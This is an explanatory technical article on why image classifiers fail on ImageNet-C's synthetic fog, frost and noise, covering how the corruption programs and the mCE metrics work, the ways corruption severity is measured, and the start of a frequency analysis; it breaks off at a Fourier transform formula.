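# What image classifiers' failures on fog, frost and other corruptions show about their grasp of object classes

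## The question and the three explanations of a failure

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list of categories. Today's classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's millions of internal numbers until its answers fit a large collection of labelled pictures, so nobody has to write rules for telling a swing from a lighthouse. These networks do very well on new pictures of the same sort but often do much worse on pictures with added noise, blur or artificial weather, and researchers disagree about what that shows.

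A classifier may name the object in a photograph correctly, then name a different object when a program adds artificial fog and changes nothing else. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) shows selected pictures with synthetic fog, snow and motion blur that EfficientNet, a strong network at the time, misclassified. Three explanations of such an error are possible. The fog may have hidden the object. The object may still be clearly visible, but the picture's contrast and brightness may be so unlike those of the training pictures that the network misclassifies it. Or the network may never have had a firm grasp of the category, and may have relied on cues that fog removes.

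The corruption did not hide everything in the printed examples, since a second EfficientNet, trained differently, classified them correctly. Hand-picked examples prove little by themselves, but the overall results support the same conclusion. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark that adds fifteen kinds of synthetic corruption to photographs, the standard network classified 66.6% of the images correctly and the second network 77.8%. So at least 11% of the images still contained usable evidence that the standard network missed. Lucky guesses among a thousand categories could explain only a small part of that difference.

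The other two explanations are harder to tell apart. The second network's training drew on a pool of 300 million extra unlabeled photographs. It also used randomly altered copies of photographs, and some alterations, such as changes in brightness and contrast, overlap slightly with the benchmark's corruptions. The network may have acquired a better grasp of the categories, or only more tolerance for washed-out pictures.

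### Accuracy, distributions and augmentation

Most experiments on this question use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a guide to automated content analysis, gives ResNet-50 as its example of a popular classifier. This fifty-layer network was trained on a million ImageNet photographs and can sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Such a network attaches a confidence score to its answers. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the highest-scoring category matches the true label, and top-1 error is the share for which it does not.

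The confidence score is a poor guide to what the network has grasped. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports that the network's median confidence on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs was 86.7% when its answer was correct and 33.7% when it was wrong. The same network had a median confidence of about 88% on artificial images that no person could recognise.

A distribution is, loosely, the population a set of pictures comes from, together with how often each sort of picture appears in it. In the standard set-up, the training and test pictures come from the same distribution, so a cue that accompanies a category in training will usually accompany it in the test as well. High test accuracy therefore does not show which cues a network uses. A foggy copy of a test photograph is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the network trained on, unless the training also included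 foggy pictures. In data augmentation, engineers alter the training pictures but keep the labels, so that the network learns to give a shifted, darkened or noisy copy the same label as the original. Noise in a test picture is therefore not new to a network that trained on noisy copies.

### Average case and worst case

Fog and noise are not the only changes that make classifiers fail. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone has computed in order to make a particular classifier err. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, separate the two with a pair of formulas. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a picture, $y$ its true label and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of pictures and labels. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that $f(x)=y$. A corruption is a function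 $c$ that turns $x$ into, say, a foggy copy $c(x)$ without any regard to $f$. Corruption robustness is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

In words: draw a corruption from the set $C$, ideally as often as it occurs in the world, measure the accuracy on pictures that have undergone it, and average over the draws. If half of all corrupted pictures were foggy and half noisy, and a classifier named 60% of the foggy and 40% of the noisy ones correctly, its corruption robustness would be 50%. Adversarial robustness, in the form that Hendrycks and Dietterich give, is

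$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is a pattern of changes to the pixel values, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, and the budget $b$ is a small upper limit on that size. The formula takes a minimum over $\delta$ instead of an average over corruptions, so it measures accuracy under the most harmful change within the budget. It uses a single $\delta$ for all pictures, but in practice attackers usually compute a new one for each picture, which is a harsher test.

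A network's robustness to adversarial attacks does not reliably predict its robustness to fog and other corruptions. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) cites earlier findings that networks made robust to adversarial perturbations can do worse on fog and brightness than normally trained networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, found that a defence which attackers had already broken still made predictions steadier under ordinary noise, blur and weather.

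*Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) describes adding random impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, to pictures sent to Google's commercial labelling service. At a noise level of 35%, the labels changed on every ImageNet sample tested, although people could still make out the content. The paper calls adding such noise an "attack", which can mislead, because random noise of this kind is a corruption whatever the intention behind it.

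### Information loss, statistics mismatch and semantic fragility

Information loss means that the corruption removed the evidence any observer would need to identify the object. An error of this kind shows nothing about the classifier's grasp of the category. Such errors certainly occur. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change of brightness does, and that their corruption strengths, from severity 1 to 5, run "from negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity 5 because the object is often no longer visible. That was a judgement by eye, and such judgements can be wrong. Xie and colleagues' selected examples include a picture of a swing that they call "barely recognizable by human", yet their network named it correctly. One observer's success is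 enough to rule out information loss for a picture, but the failure of several observers only makes it likely.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) tries to measure how much category information an alteration destroys. Its premise is that lost accuracy depends on both this destruction and how much a model relies on a feature. The method computes features for clean and altered pictures and compares the spread between categories with the spread within them. If blur makes the categories overlap, some of the lost accuracy is due to the blur itself. But categories can overlap in one set of features and stay separate in another, so the index bounds the loss only for observers who use similar features.

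Statistics mismatch is a failure in which usable class information remains, but the corruption has shifted pixel or feature statistics away from those of the training images. Low-level image statistics are properties such as brightness, contrast, noise level and frequency content, which a program can compute without identifying what the picture shows. Suppose fog halves the contrast everywhere. The edges stay in place, but each produces half its usual response in the network's early layers, and later layers with thresholds suited to the old range no longer respond properly. The network may then give a wrong answer even if it has learned the category very well.

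Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, set three requirements for a test of whether a network depends on surface statistics: an alteration must leave the object recognisable to people, change the image statistics markedly, and produce a measurable gap in accuracy. They tested convolutional networks (CNNs), then the dominant kind in image recognition, by removing some spatial frequencies from small pictures of house numbers and everyday objects. Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across an image, low for broad shading and high for fine detail. Networks trained on one version of the pictures lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy on another. Jo and Bengio took this as evidence that networks learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts. If the pictures were as recognisable as they looked, the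 result rules out information loss. It doesn't establish their conclusion, because a network that had learned a cat's shape well could show the same gap if the filtering upset its thresholds.

"Semantic fragility" is not an established term. Here it means that the class decision depends on cues that can change while the object stays recognisable, and that this dependence shows across many kinds of change. If one kind were enough, every error in light fog would count as semantic fragility by definition, and there would be nothing left to investigate. The idea is older than the term. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that their benchmarks would lead to networks that do not rely on "cues inessential to the object's class". An earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), paired ImageNet-C with a second test, which used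 new drawing styles and unfamiliar species to vary only superficial aspects of the object, without corrupting the picture. That second test, which they replaced in 2019, was closer to a test of class structure than fog is.

Psychologists make a related distinction between performance and competence. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone's argument that performance on a task may not reflect the underlying competence, because of how the task reaches the person or machine. In this sense, statistics mismatch is a failure of performance, while semantic fragility is a lack of competence.

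The explanations are compatible. Heavy fog may hide the object in one photograph and only lower the contrast in another. A network may also use both good and bad cues. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019), following Jo and Bengio, attributes the success of convolutional networks on new pictures partly to high-level semantics and partly to surface regularities.

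Reliance on texture, meaning surface pattern such as fur or scales, can fit any of the three explanations. Noise disturbs texture statistics, which suggests mismatch. A cat with strange fur is still a cat, so a network that needs the usual fur is fragile. But where two breeds of dog differ mainly in their coats, texture defines the class, and a blur that erases it has destroyed information. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* relays the objection that a network may rely on texture because a biased dataset rewarded it for doing so, which would not show that networks in general see differently from people.

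### What each explanation predicts

The definitions lead to different expectations for six kinds of evidence. In the table, "statistical correction" means readjusting the averages and variances that a trained network uses to rescale its features, without teaching it anything new about the categories.

| Evidence | Information loss | Statistics mismatch | Semantic fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency tests | All classifiers fail once the corruption removes the frequencies that carry the object's form | Failures depend on which frequencies varied during training | The network needs frequencies that people can do without |
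| Retraining on altered images | Little gain, even from training on the same corruption | Large gain on that corruption and on others with similar statistics | Narrow gains, unless the training changes which cues the network uses |
| Statistical correction | No gain | Much of the lost accuracy returns | Most of the loss remains |
| Human performance | People fail on the same images | People succeed | People succeed, and also where style, pose or setting changes and the network fails |
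| Pattern of errors | Wrong answers fit what is still visible | Wrong answers follow the corruption, whatever the object | Wrong answers follow a misleading cue, such as a shared texture |
| Real conditions | Real fog of equal density does equal harm | Real fog harms only as far as it shifts the same statistics | Failures extend to real fog and to other unfamiliar conditions |

No single row of the table can show which explanation is right. Retraining results are especially hard to interpret. When Jo and Bengio trained networks on all versions of their pictures together, the gap closed, but they doubted this meant the networks had learned the concepts. Their doubt is reasonable, but it means they would not have accepted a closed gap as evidence for statistics mismatch.

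Comparisons with people also need care because, as Jo and Bengio themselves stress, a person has seen objects under a far wider range of lighting, viewpoints and obstructions than a network trained on one dataset has. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, add that human bias can distort how researchers interpret the results.

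Error patterns, too, depend on training as well as understanding. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) compares networks by how close in meaning their wrong answers are to the right ones on small, corrupted images from 100 categories. When the corruption was mildest, a standard network made the closest mistakes on 11 of 19 corruption types. When it was most severe, the standard network made the closest mistakes on only 4 types, while a network trained with information about which categories are related did so on 9. A sensible-looking mistake may therefore reflect what the training rewarded.

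### The inference in current research

Researchers still use corruption tests to draw conclusions about a model's grasp of meaning, often by treating stable performance as evidence of understanding. In *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Stricker and Rambach (2026) present CC-CLIP, a system that detects objects in the wrong surroundings, such as a runner on a highway. It builds on CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with text. They corrupted the test photographs to check that the system judges by the meaning of the subject and its setting, not by superficial features of the image. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance, in percent, that the system ranks a random anomalous picture above a random normal one. Guessing would score 50.

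CC-CLIP scored 80.21 on clean pictures, 80.11 under heavy JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and 79.40 under Gaussian noise. Mishra and colleagues regard this stability as support for semantic reasoning. Under heavy blur the score fell to 77.40, and they attribute the larger drop to blur destroying semantic object structure. Since they count both the stable scores and the drop in favour of semantic reasoning, it is not clear what result could have counted against it.

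Other explanations could account for the same numbers. Compression and noise mostly disturb fine detail and leave broad areas of colour and the general layout intact, so the performance of a detector that relied on the typical colour of a highway would also change little. CLIP's own image encoder, which Mishra and colleagues kept frozen, may already have been tolerant of these corruptions. They report no results for any other system under the same corruptions, so we can't tell from this test which explanation is right. CC-CLIP may well reason about context, and some of their other experiments address that more directly.

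*Semantic Manipulation Localization* (2026) draws a similar inference about a system that finds edited regions in pictures, but compares it with rival methods. The system stayed ahead of them under blur, compression and noise, which the paper credits to "semantic anchoring". This comparison is better evidence, though the lead could still come from some other difference between the methods.

Two further papers from 2026 show that stability under corruption and reliance on semantics do not always go together. *SEED* (2026) tests methods for reconstructing a sequence of edits to a face. At higher noise levels, the best method was built on high-frequency features, that is, on fine detail, which shows that a method can be relatively stable without using object meaning. However, all the methods did poorly under severe noise, and fine detail is legitimate evidence in forensic work, so the result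 does not carry over directly to naming objects. *FAIR* (2026) reports the converse for a detector of AI-generated images whose training ties it to large-scale structure. Under mild and moderate JPEG compression, this detector was more robust than a baseline that matches local noise. Very heavy compression breaks a picture into visible blocks, and according to the paper, the detector mistakes the block edges for real structure, while the baseline is less prone to this error.

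## How the fog, frost and other test images are made

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by writing a short program for each of fifteen corruptions and running it at five severities on ImageNet's validation photographs. The fog and frost images are therefore altered photographs, not pictures taken in fog or through an icy window. Each photograph has 75 corrupted versions, all with the original label. What a classifier's error on one of these versions can show depends on how the program changed the photograph. The fog and frost programs are simple enough to follow step by step.

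### Fifteen corruptions, five severities

The fifteen corruptions fall into four groups. The table gives the cause or the effect that Hendrycks and Dietterich name for each.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light), shot noise (the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus (wrong focus), glass (a frosted window), motion (a fast-moving camera), zoom (a camera rushing towards the object) |
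| Weather | Snow, frost (ice crystals on a lens or window), fog, brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | Contrast (lighting and the object's colour), elastic transformation (stretched or squeezed regions), pixelation (enlarging a small picture), JPEG (lossy compression) |

Most of these corruptions are physically motivated only in the weak sense that each is modelled on a real cause. One or a few numbers set the strength of each. The open-source library yamle contains an adapted copy of the programs, with the settings for each severity. For pictures more than 64 pixels wide, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 at severity 1 and 0.38 at severity 5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Impulse noise replaces 3% of the pixel values at severity 1 and 27% at severity 5. The contrast program moves every pixel towards the picture's average colour, leaving 40% of the original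 contrast at severity 1 and 5% at severity 5.

The severity fixes the settings but not the exact result, so each photograph gets its own fog cloud, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on the fifteen corruptions, because they want to measure how well a network performs on changes it has not seen. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation.

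### Fog

The fog program first draws a random cloud pattern with the diamond-square algorithm, a method for generating artificial landscapes. The algorithm starts with values at the corners of a large square. It sets the centre to the average of the four corners plus a random offset, then sets the midpoint of each side to the average of its nearest neighbours plus another offset. This makes four smaller squares, and the algorithm repeats both steps on them until every pixel has a value. The offsets shrink each round, so the early rounds produce broad banks of fog and the later ones add wisps. The program then rescales the pattern to run from 0 to 1.

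The program then mixes the pattern into the photograph. Let $x$ be a pixel's original value between 0 and 1, $p$ the pattern's value at the same spot, $t$ the strength of the fog and $m$ the highest value anywhere in the photograph. In yamle's copy of the code, the new value is

$$x' = (x + t\,p)\,\frac{m}{m+t}.$$

Most photographs contain at least one nearly white spot, so $m$ is usually close to 1. The formula then becomes a weighted average, with weight $1/(1+t)$ on the photograph and the rest on the cloud. The table shows these weights for each severity, along with the frost settings explained below. "Decay" controls how fast the cloud's random offsets shrink; the lower it is, the rougher the cloud.

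| Severity | Fog: photograph | Fog: cloud | Fog: decay | Frost: photograph | Frost: ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Even the mildest fog removes 60% of the photograph's contrast, the same amount as the contrast program removes at severity 1. Between severities 3 and 4 the weights stay the same and only the cloud becomes rougher. Each round divides the offsets by the square of the decay number, so they shrink to a quarter of their previous size at severity 1 and to about half at severity 5. Severe fog is therefore thicker and more finely patterned than mild fog, so if a network's error rises with severity, lower contrast may be only part of the reason.

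The factor $m/(m+t)$ keeps every brightness value within the photograph's original range, so the program never has to cut off values that are too bright. Anyone who knew the cloud pattern and the strength could subtract the fog and recover the photograph almost perfectly, apart from rounding and any later compression. At severity 5, rounding reduces 256 brightness levels to about 64, but most outlines survive. A person or a network doesn't know the pattern and has to tell cloud from object by appearance, which is harder when the cloud is rough.

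### Frost

The frost program uses photographs of real ice. It picks one at random, cuts out a random piece of the right size and adds it to the picture. With pixel values from 0 to 255, and $q$ for the value of the ice photograph, the rule is

$$x' = \min(255,\; a\,x + b\,q),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two frost weights in the table. At every severity they add up to more than 1, so the result often exceeds 255 where the photograph and the ice are both bright, and the program cuts it off there.

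Suppose two neighbouring pixels on a white bird have the values 200 and 160, and bright ice with the value 220 covers both. At severity 3 the sums are 294 and 266. Both are clipped to 255, so the edge between them disappears, and no correction of contrast or brightness can restore it. On a dark bird with the values 60 and 20, the same ice gives 196 and 168, and the edge keeps 70% of its strength. Frost therefore completely removes some evidence, mainly in bright regions, whereas fog mostly weakens evidence and mixes it with the fog's own pattern.

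Frost images are made by adding a photograph of ice to a test picture. The result is closer to a double exposure than to real frost, which scatters and blocks the light behind it. The code in yamle lists six ice photographs but picks at random from only the first five, so the ice in every frosty picture it makes comes from one of just five photographs.

### What the fog program leaves out

Real fog hides distant things more than near ones. In the standard optical model, the light that reaches the camera is

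$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1-e^{-\beta d}).$$

Here $J$ is the light that would arrive from an object in clear air, $d$ is the object's distance, $\beta$ is the fog's density and $A$ is the fog's brightness. The factor $e^{-\beta d}$ is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog, and scattered daylight replaces the rest.

In a dense fog with $\beta = 0.03$ per metre and $A = 0.9$, 74% of the light from an animal 10 metres away gets through. If the animal has a dark coat ($J = 0.2$) with a pale patch ($J = 0.6$), the coat appears as 0.38 and the patch as 0.68. At 100 metres only 5% of the light gets through, and the coat appears as 0.87 and the patch as 0.89, so the patch is barely visible. ImageNet-C's fog at severity 1, with a cloud value of 0.9, turns the same two shades into 0.62 and 0.78 at either distance.

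When $m = 1$, the ImageNet-C formula is the optical model with $e^{-\beta d}$ fixed at $1/(1+t)$ and $A$ replaced by the random cloud. The program thus adds fog of uneven brightness but treats everything in a photograph as equally far away, because it has no information about distance. *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a packaged version of these programs on PyPI, accepts only a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a severity and the name or number of a corruption.

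For close-up photographs this makes the fog implausibly thick. A dog two metres from the camera would lose about 6% of its contrast in the dense fog of the example. At severity 1 it loses 60%, which would require fog thick enough to almost hide everything more than six or seven metres away.

Because ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, it weakens object and background equally. In real fog, the background fades first while a nearby object stays visible, so a network that relied on the background would lose its cue. The optical model also describes light, whereas ImageNet-C's program works on stored pixel values. Cameras do not record these values in simple proportion to light.

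ImageNet-3DCC, which Kar, Yeo and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the fog depend on distance. ImageNet photographs come without depth measurements, so a neural network first estimates the distance at each pixel. The fog program uses that estimate as $d$, so distant parts of the scene fade first. Other programs in the set use the same depth map to blur whatever lies outside the plane of focus, or to imitate camera motion by smearing near objects more than far ones. Estimates from a single photograph can be wrong, and they often give only relative distances, so the density of this fog does not exactly match that of any real fog. Only tests on real pictures can establish whether the more realistic physics predicts errors in real fog any better.

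### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so averaging raw error rates would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead compare each network with AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard approach to ImageNet. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

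$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen values in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A second measure looks only at how much the error rises above the error on clean pictures:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}.$$

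Relative mCE is the average of these values. The two measures can disagree, as an invented example with two corruptions shows. All figures are error rates in percent.

| | Clean | Fog, severities 1 to 5 | Noise, severities 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44 | 56, 64, 70, 76, 84 | 72, 80, 86, 90, 92 |
| New network | 24 | 32, 40, 46, 52, 60 | 50, 62, 72, 80, 86 |

For fog, the new network's errors add up to 230 and AlexNet's to 350, which gives a corruption error of 66%. For noise, the sums are 350 and 420, or 83%. The mCE is about 75, a clear improvement on AlexNet. The relative measure subtracts five times each network's clean error from its sums. Fog then gives 110/130, or 85%, and noise gives 230/200, or 115%, for an average very close to 100. The new network makes fewer mistakes on both clean and corrupted images, but corruption adds about as many mistakes for it as for AlexNet.

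Real networks showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50, a design from 2015, had a clean error of 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7. Its corruption error for fog was 66, meaning it made about two thirds as many errors on foggy pictures as AlexNet did. Its corruption error was lower only for brightness, at 57, and was highest for glass blur, at 89. On clean photographs ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so its lead shrank under every corruption, though only very slightly for brightness.

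ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105.0. If all fifteen corruptions were equally hard for AlexNet, ResNet-50's mCE and relative mCE would mean that corruption raised AlexNet's error by about 33 points, from 43.5% to about 77%, and ResNet-50's by about 35 points, from 23.9% to about 59%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the lower mCE came mostly from better overall accuracy.

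The relative measure penalizes accurate networks, however. If a corruption were so strong that every network could only guess among the thousand categories, each would err 99.9% of the time. ResNet-50's error would rise by 76.0 points and AlexNet's by 56.4, giving ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 135%, although both networks would perform equally badly. Any benchmark images that no longer show the object therefore raise an accurate network's relative score, so a value just above 100% does not prove that ResNet-50 handled usable evidence worse than AlexNet.

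The stagnation did not extend to every design of the time. DenseNet-121 had a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50, at 25.6%, but a lower mCE, at 73.4, and a lower relative mCE, at 92.8. Its advantage on corrupted pictures therefore can't have come from general accuracy. The much larger ResNeXt-101 reached an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

### Whether the label survives

Both measures count every answer that differs from the original label as an error, which is fair only if the object is still visible. Mu and Gilmer (2019) addressed this problem when designing *MNIST-C*, a benchmark that applies corruptions to MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They started with 31 corruptions and gave each a severity that made networks err but left the digit readable. They then kept a varied set of fifteen, including a fog made with the same diamond-square method.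 They checked readability by looking through the pictures themselves and did not measure how well other people could read them.

A plain convolutional network got 99.22% of the clean digits right and 91.21% of the corrupted ones, so its error rate rose about elevenfold. Comparing networks gives better evidence of whether the corrupted digits were still readable. On the foggy digits the plain network scored 91.68%, while a capsule network, a design meant to represent how parts form a whole, scored 16.31%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The capsule network had done slightly better than the plain one on clean digits. Since the plain network could read most of the foggy digits, the capsule network's failure on them can't be due to missing evidence. Mu and Gilmer also trained the plain network on one corruption at a time, and it then read at least 98.5% of the digits under each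 of the fifteen corruptions, so nearly every picture still contained enough evidence to identify the digit.

If designers increase a corruption's severity until networks fail, the high error rates are partly a result of the design and don't measure how often networks fail in ordinary use. MNIST-C can show that failure on readable digits is possible and which networks are most prone to it.

It is harder to be sure that corrupted pictures still show their class in ImageNet than in a set of digits. A digit is a bold stroke with only nine alternatives, while some of ImageNet's thousand categories differ only in fine detail. Leaving out every image at severity 5 would, for some corruptions, discard many usable pictures. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an Inception v3 network on noisy ImageNet photographs, and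 it classified 57% of the pictures correctly under Gaussian noise of severity 5, so more than half of them still contained usable evidence of their class.

Low contrast can also leave the evidence of an object's class intact. Ford and colleagues report that a normally trained network got 85.7% right at the most severe contrast setting on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. In yamle's settings, that level leaves 15% of the contrast in pictures of this size. The same severity leaves 5% in full-sized ImageNet pictures, so the result does not carry over to them directly.

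So a severity cutoff would discard many valid test pictures and might still keep some invalid ones, such as a white bird under bright frost at severity 3. Judging each picture separately would be better, ideally by measuring how well people recognise the object in it.

### The effect of saving the pictures

The 57% applies only to pictures that Ford and colleagues corrupted in the computer's memory and passed straight to the network. The same network got 10% right on the files that Hendrycks and Dietterich released. Those files are lightly compressed JPEGs, which lose some fine detail, so a noisy picture in ImageNet-C has undergone two corruptions, noise and compression. In one example, the network identified a space shuttle with 99% confidence before compression but called it a submarine with 52% confidence afterwards, though the two pictures look almost the same.

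The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities, for a standard Inception v3 network and for the one trained on noise.

| Corruption | Standard, in memory | Standard, released files | Noise-trained, in memory | Noise-trained, released files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 36.6 | 67.5 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 34.3 | 67.5 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 34.7 | 66.4 | 37.7 |
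| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 31.1 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 19.3 | 39.4 | 29.8 |

The measured benefit of training on noise depended on where the test images came from. The training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 27 points on images corrupted in memory, but by less than 4 points on the released image files.

The drop for the noise-trained network illustrates a mismatch in noise statistics. The noise it had trained on varied independently from one pixel to the next, and compression disturbs that independence while hardly changing what a person sees. The network had probably learned to filter out one specific kind of noise. Ford and colleagues write of the "extreme brittleness" of neural networks, but the standard network lost only 3 to 4 points under the three kinds of noise, so the extreme sensitivity came with the noise training.

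But compression may not be the whole explanation. The standard network lost 9 points on defocus blur, which leaves little fine detail for compression to spoil. Another difference between the two sets of pictures, such as their size, could have contributed, since a blur with a fixed radius in pixels does less harm to a larger picture.

### Grouping corruptions and measuring their strength

Two of the four groups in ImageNet-C, "noise" and "blur", are named for how a picture looks, and the other two, "weather" and "digital", for where the damage came from. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, classify source and visible effect separately. The source can be the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing that turns sensor data into a picture, or the transfer of data through the system. Visible effects include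 noise, blur and a change of colour. Combining sources with effects gives twelve groups. They use "causal" only to refer to the stage at which the damage arises, and do not claim to have measured causes and effects by experiment.

This scheme keeps fog, frost and snow together, as effects of the weather or of the medium between camera and object. It moves brightness from weather to illumination and puts the four digital corruptions in four different groups. Such choices change the reported group averages. ResNet-50's average corruption error on ImageNet-C's weather group is 69 with brightness and 73 without it. Neither scheme groups fog with contrast, although the fog program works largely by lowering contrast. Testing whether a network fails because of shifted image statistics would require grouping corruptions by the statistics they shift.

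Becker and colleagues also measured how strongly each corruption alters a picture at each severity. They applied ImageNet-C's programs, among others, to 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection for testing object detectors, and compared the clean and corrupted versions. The table gives two of their measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, compares pixel values, and a lower number means a bigger change. LPIPS compares the features a trained neural network computes from each picture, and a higher number means a bigger change.

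| Severity | Fog: PSNR | Fog: LPIPS | Frost: PSNR | Frost: LPIPS | Gaussian noise: PSNR | Gaussian noise: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 | 0.206 | 12.4 | 0.248 | 22.3 | 0.329 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 0.255 | 10.6 | 0.342 | 19.0 | 0.419 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 0.311 | 9.7 | 0.394 | 15.8 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 0.340 | 10.3 | 0.403 | 13.1 | 0.595 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 0.404 | 9.8 | 0.434 | 10.6 | 0.664 |

The steps between severities are uneven. Fog's PSNR hardly changes from severity 3 to 4, since only the roughness of the cloud differs. A frosted image is closer to the original in pixel values at severity 4 than at severity 3. This is because the photograph's weight falls while the ice keeps the same weight, so the sum is less overexposed. The extra saturation corruption drains nearly all the colour from a picture at severity 2 but doubles it at severity 3, which changes the picture less by both measures.

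The same severity also means different things for different corruptions. The mildest fog alters a picture more than noise of severity 3 does when measured by PSNR, but much less when measured by LPIPS. Fog shifts the brightness of whole regions, which changes pixel values a great deal but leaves local patterns largely intact, while noise disrupts local patterns more and changes pixel values less. An mCE counts every severity of every corruption the same way, so it can't show whether a network tolerates more fog than noise in any physical or visual sense.

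Comparisons between benchmarks are even less reliable. In a different set, which simulates camera and system failures, the fog program's LPIPS ranges from 0.155 to 0.690 over five severities, compared with 0.206 to 0.404 in ImageNet-C. Fog at severity 5 is therefore a much stronger change in that set than in ImageNet-C. Becker and colleagues also report the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is harder to compare across sets. Two blur programs with similar PSNR and LPIPS at severity 5 differ twelvefold in SSIM, which suggests that it was calculated differently for each.

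None of these numbers measures whether the object is still recognisable, and Becker and colleagues do not offer them as measures of how hard the task has become. A uniform grey veil gives a very poor PSNR but leaves every outline in place. A small bright patch of frost over a bird's head adds little to the average error but may hide the one detail that identifies the species. LPIPS also depends on a neural network's own features, so it may exaggerate changes that disturb networks but not people.

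## Frequency analysis of corruptions and classifiers

Every corruption changes a picture more at some spatial frequencies than at others, so frequency is one way to group corruptions by the statistics they shift. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used frequency to study why training on noise makes a classifier better on some corruptions and worse on others. Their explanation works fairly well for noise but, as they reported, failed a direct test on fog. Their two main networks, a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, are both convolutional.

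### Pictures as sums of stripes

The two-dimensional Fourier transform breaks a picture into striped patterns that add up exactly to the original. Each pattern covers the whole picture with smooth light and dark bands of one width and direction. The transform gives each pattern's strength (its magnitude) and the position of its bands (its phase).

Suppose a row of four pixels has brightness values 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The row is the sum of its average, 0.5, and two waves. The slow wave completes one cycle across the row and contributes +0.4, 0, −0.4 and 0. The other is the fastest possible wave and contributes +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. Brightening every pixel by the same amount changes only the average, while a slight blur mostly shrinks the fast wave.

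For a picture $X$ with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, the formula is

$$\mathcal{F}(X)[k,l]=\sum_{a=0}^{d_1-1}\sum_{b=0}^{d_2-1}X[a,b]\;e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}\left(\frac{ka}{d_1}+\frac{lb}{d_2}\right)}.$$

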